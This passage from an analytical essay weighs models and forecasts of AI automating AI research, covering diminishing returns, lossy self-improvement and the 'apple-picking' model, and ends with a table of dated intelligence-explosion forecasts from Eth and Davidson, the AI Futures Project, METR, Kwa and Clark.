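The writer Ramez Naam has argued that building a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, so each step of self-improvement would take longer than the last. If "twice as intelligent" means twice as productive at research, this is the condition for a slowdown in Eth and Davidson's toy model. The estimates of *a*/*b* are meant to show whether that condition holds, and they don't rule it out. But Naam's argument is a weaker reason to expect modest change than to expect a slowdown, because research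 that slows by 11% with each doubling can still improve software a thousandfold within 17 months.

Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to building AI but friction uses up part of every gain. Burtsev's model accounts for such losses with the fraction of a possible improvement that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. If an improvement could lead to 1.5 times as much improvement in the next generation but only 60% of that survives, the actual multiple is 0.9, and the effect shrinks toward zero over successive generations.

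One reply is that companies can reduce the losses, and not necessarily by removing people. Burtsev points out that a company with many people in the process loses little if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently, while a fully autonomous system can lose a lot if most of its output fails its tests. Companies also learn from each other. If each of two companies gets 0.7 units of further improvement from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, the total is 1.1, so together they can keep accelerating even though neither could alone.

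Another doubt concerns which improvements AI finds. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Researchers including Lambert and Greenblatt have observed that agents mostly find the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If so, each new model might bring a burst of progress that soon runs out. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen even if AI is very good at part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's cost to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient.

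The usual answer is that better models can make harder discoveries, which is most plausible for work with a quick, reliable score. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely in "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code and solving mathematics problems, than in everything that matters to the economy. That is roughly the result to expect if companies train AI mainly on work that is easy to check. But the acceleration might not stay narrow, because an AI that was good only at optimising benchmarks could still discover, for example, a way for models to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help with many other tasks.

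### Forecasts and the events they describe

CSET's workshop report describes a disagreement about what to make of AI companies' current use of AI in research. Some observers see the beginning of the feedback that Good predicted. Others think AI tools are more like modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion. The number of tasks that agents do doesn't show which view is right, because programmers have long used programming languages to write better ones. The two sides disagree about how strong the feedback is and whether people will remain necessary. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it, and they think preliminary evidence suggests that an explosion could follow.

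Dated forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, which Whitfill and Wu describe as a scenario in which superintelligence emerges from recursive self-improvement in 2027. Kwa of METR later built a simpler, eight-parameter model based on the group's work. Cunningham and colleagues quote a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the results of a METR survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records.

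| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | March 2025 | Software progress keeps accelerating after AI has fully automated AI research, with no new hardware | 30% to 60% |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Superintelligence emerges from recursive self-improvement | 2027 |
| METR's survey | August 2025 | Effective compute, which combines computing with better algorithms, grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
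| Kwa | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Clark | May 2026 | An AI system exists that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |

Clark's 60% and the survey's 8% to 20% could both be reasonable, because Clark's forecast is about what an AI system could do, not how much faster progress would become. A company could have such a system and still wait months for each training run, or find that the successor is only slightly better. The survey also took place before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the estimates would probably be higher if METR repeated the survey today.

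Clark's date is close to OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 and a few years earlier than Kwa's. Clark's and Kwa's dates may differ partly because of their definitions, since an AI system could be able to build a successor while people still did more than 1% of a company's research. If AI did Kwa's 99% of the work 50 times as fast and people didn't reorganise the remaining 1%, research would go 34 times as fast, and the people's share would take about a third of the time.
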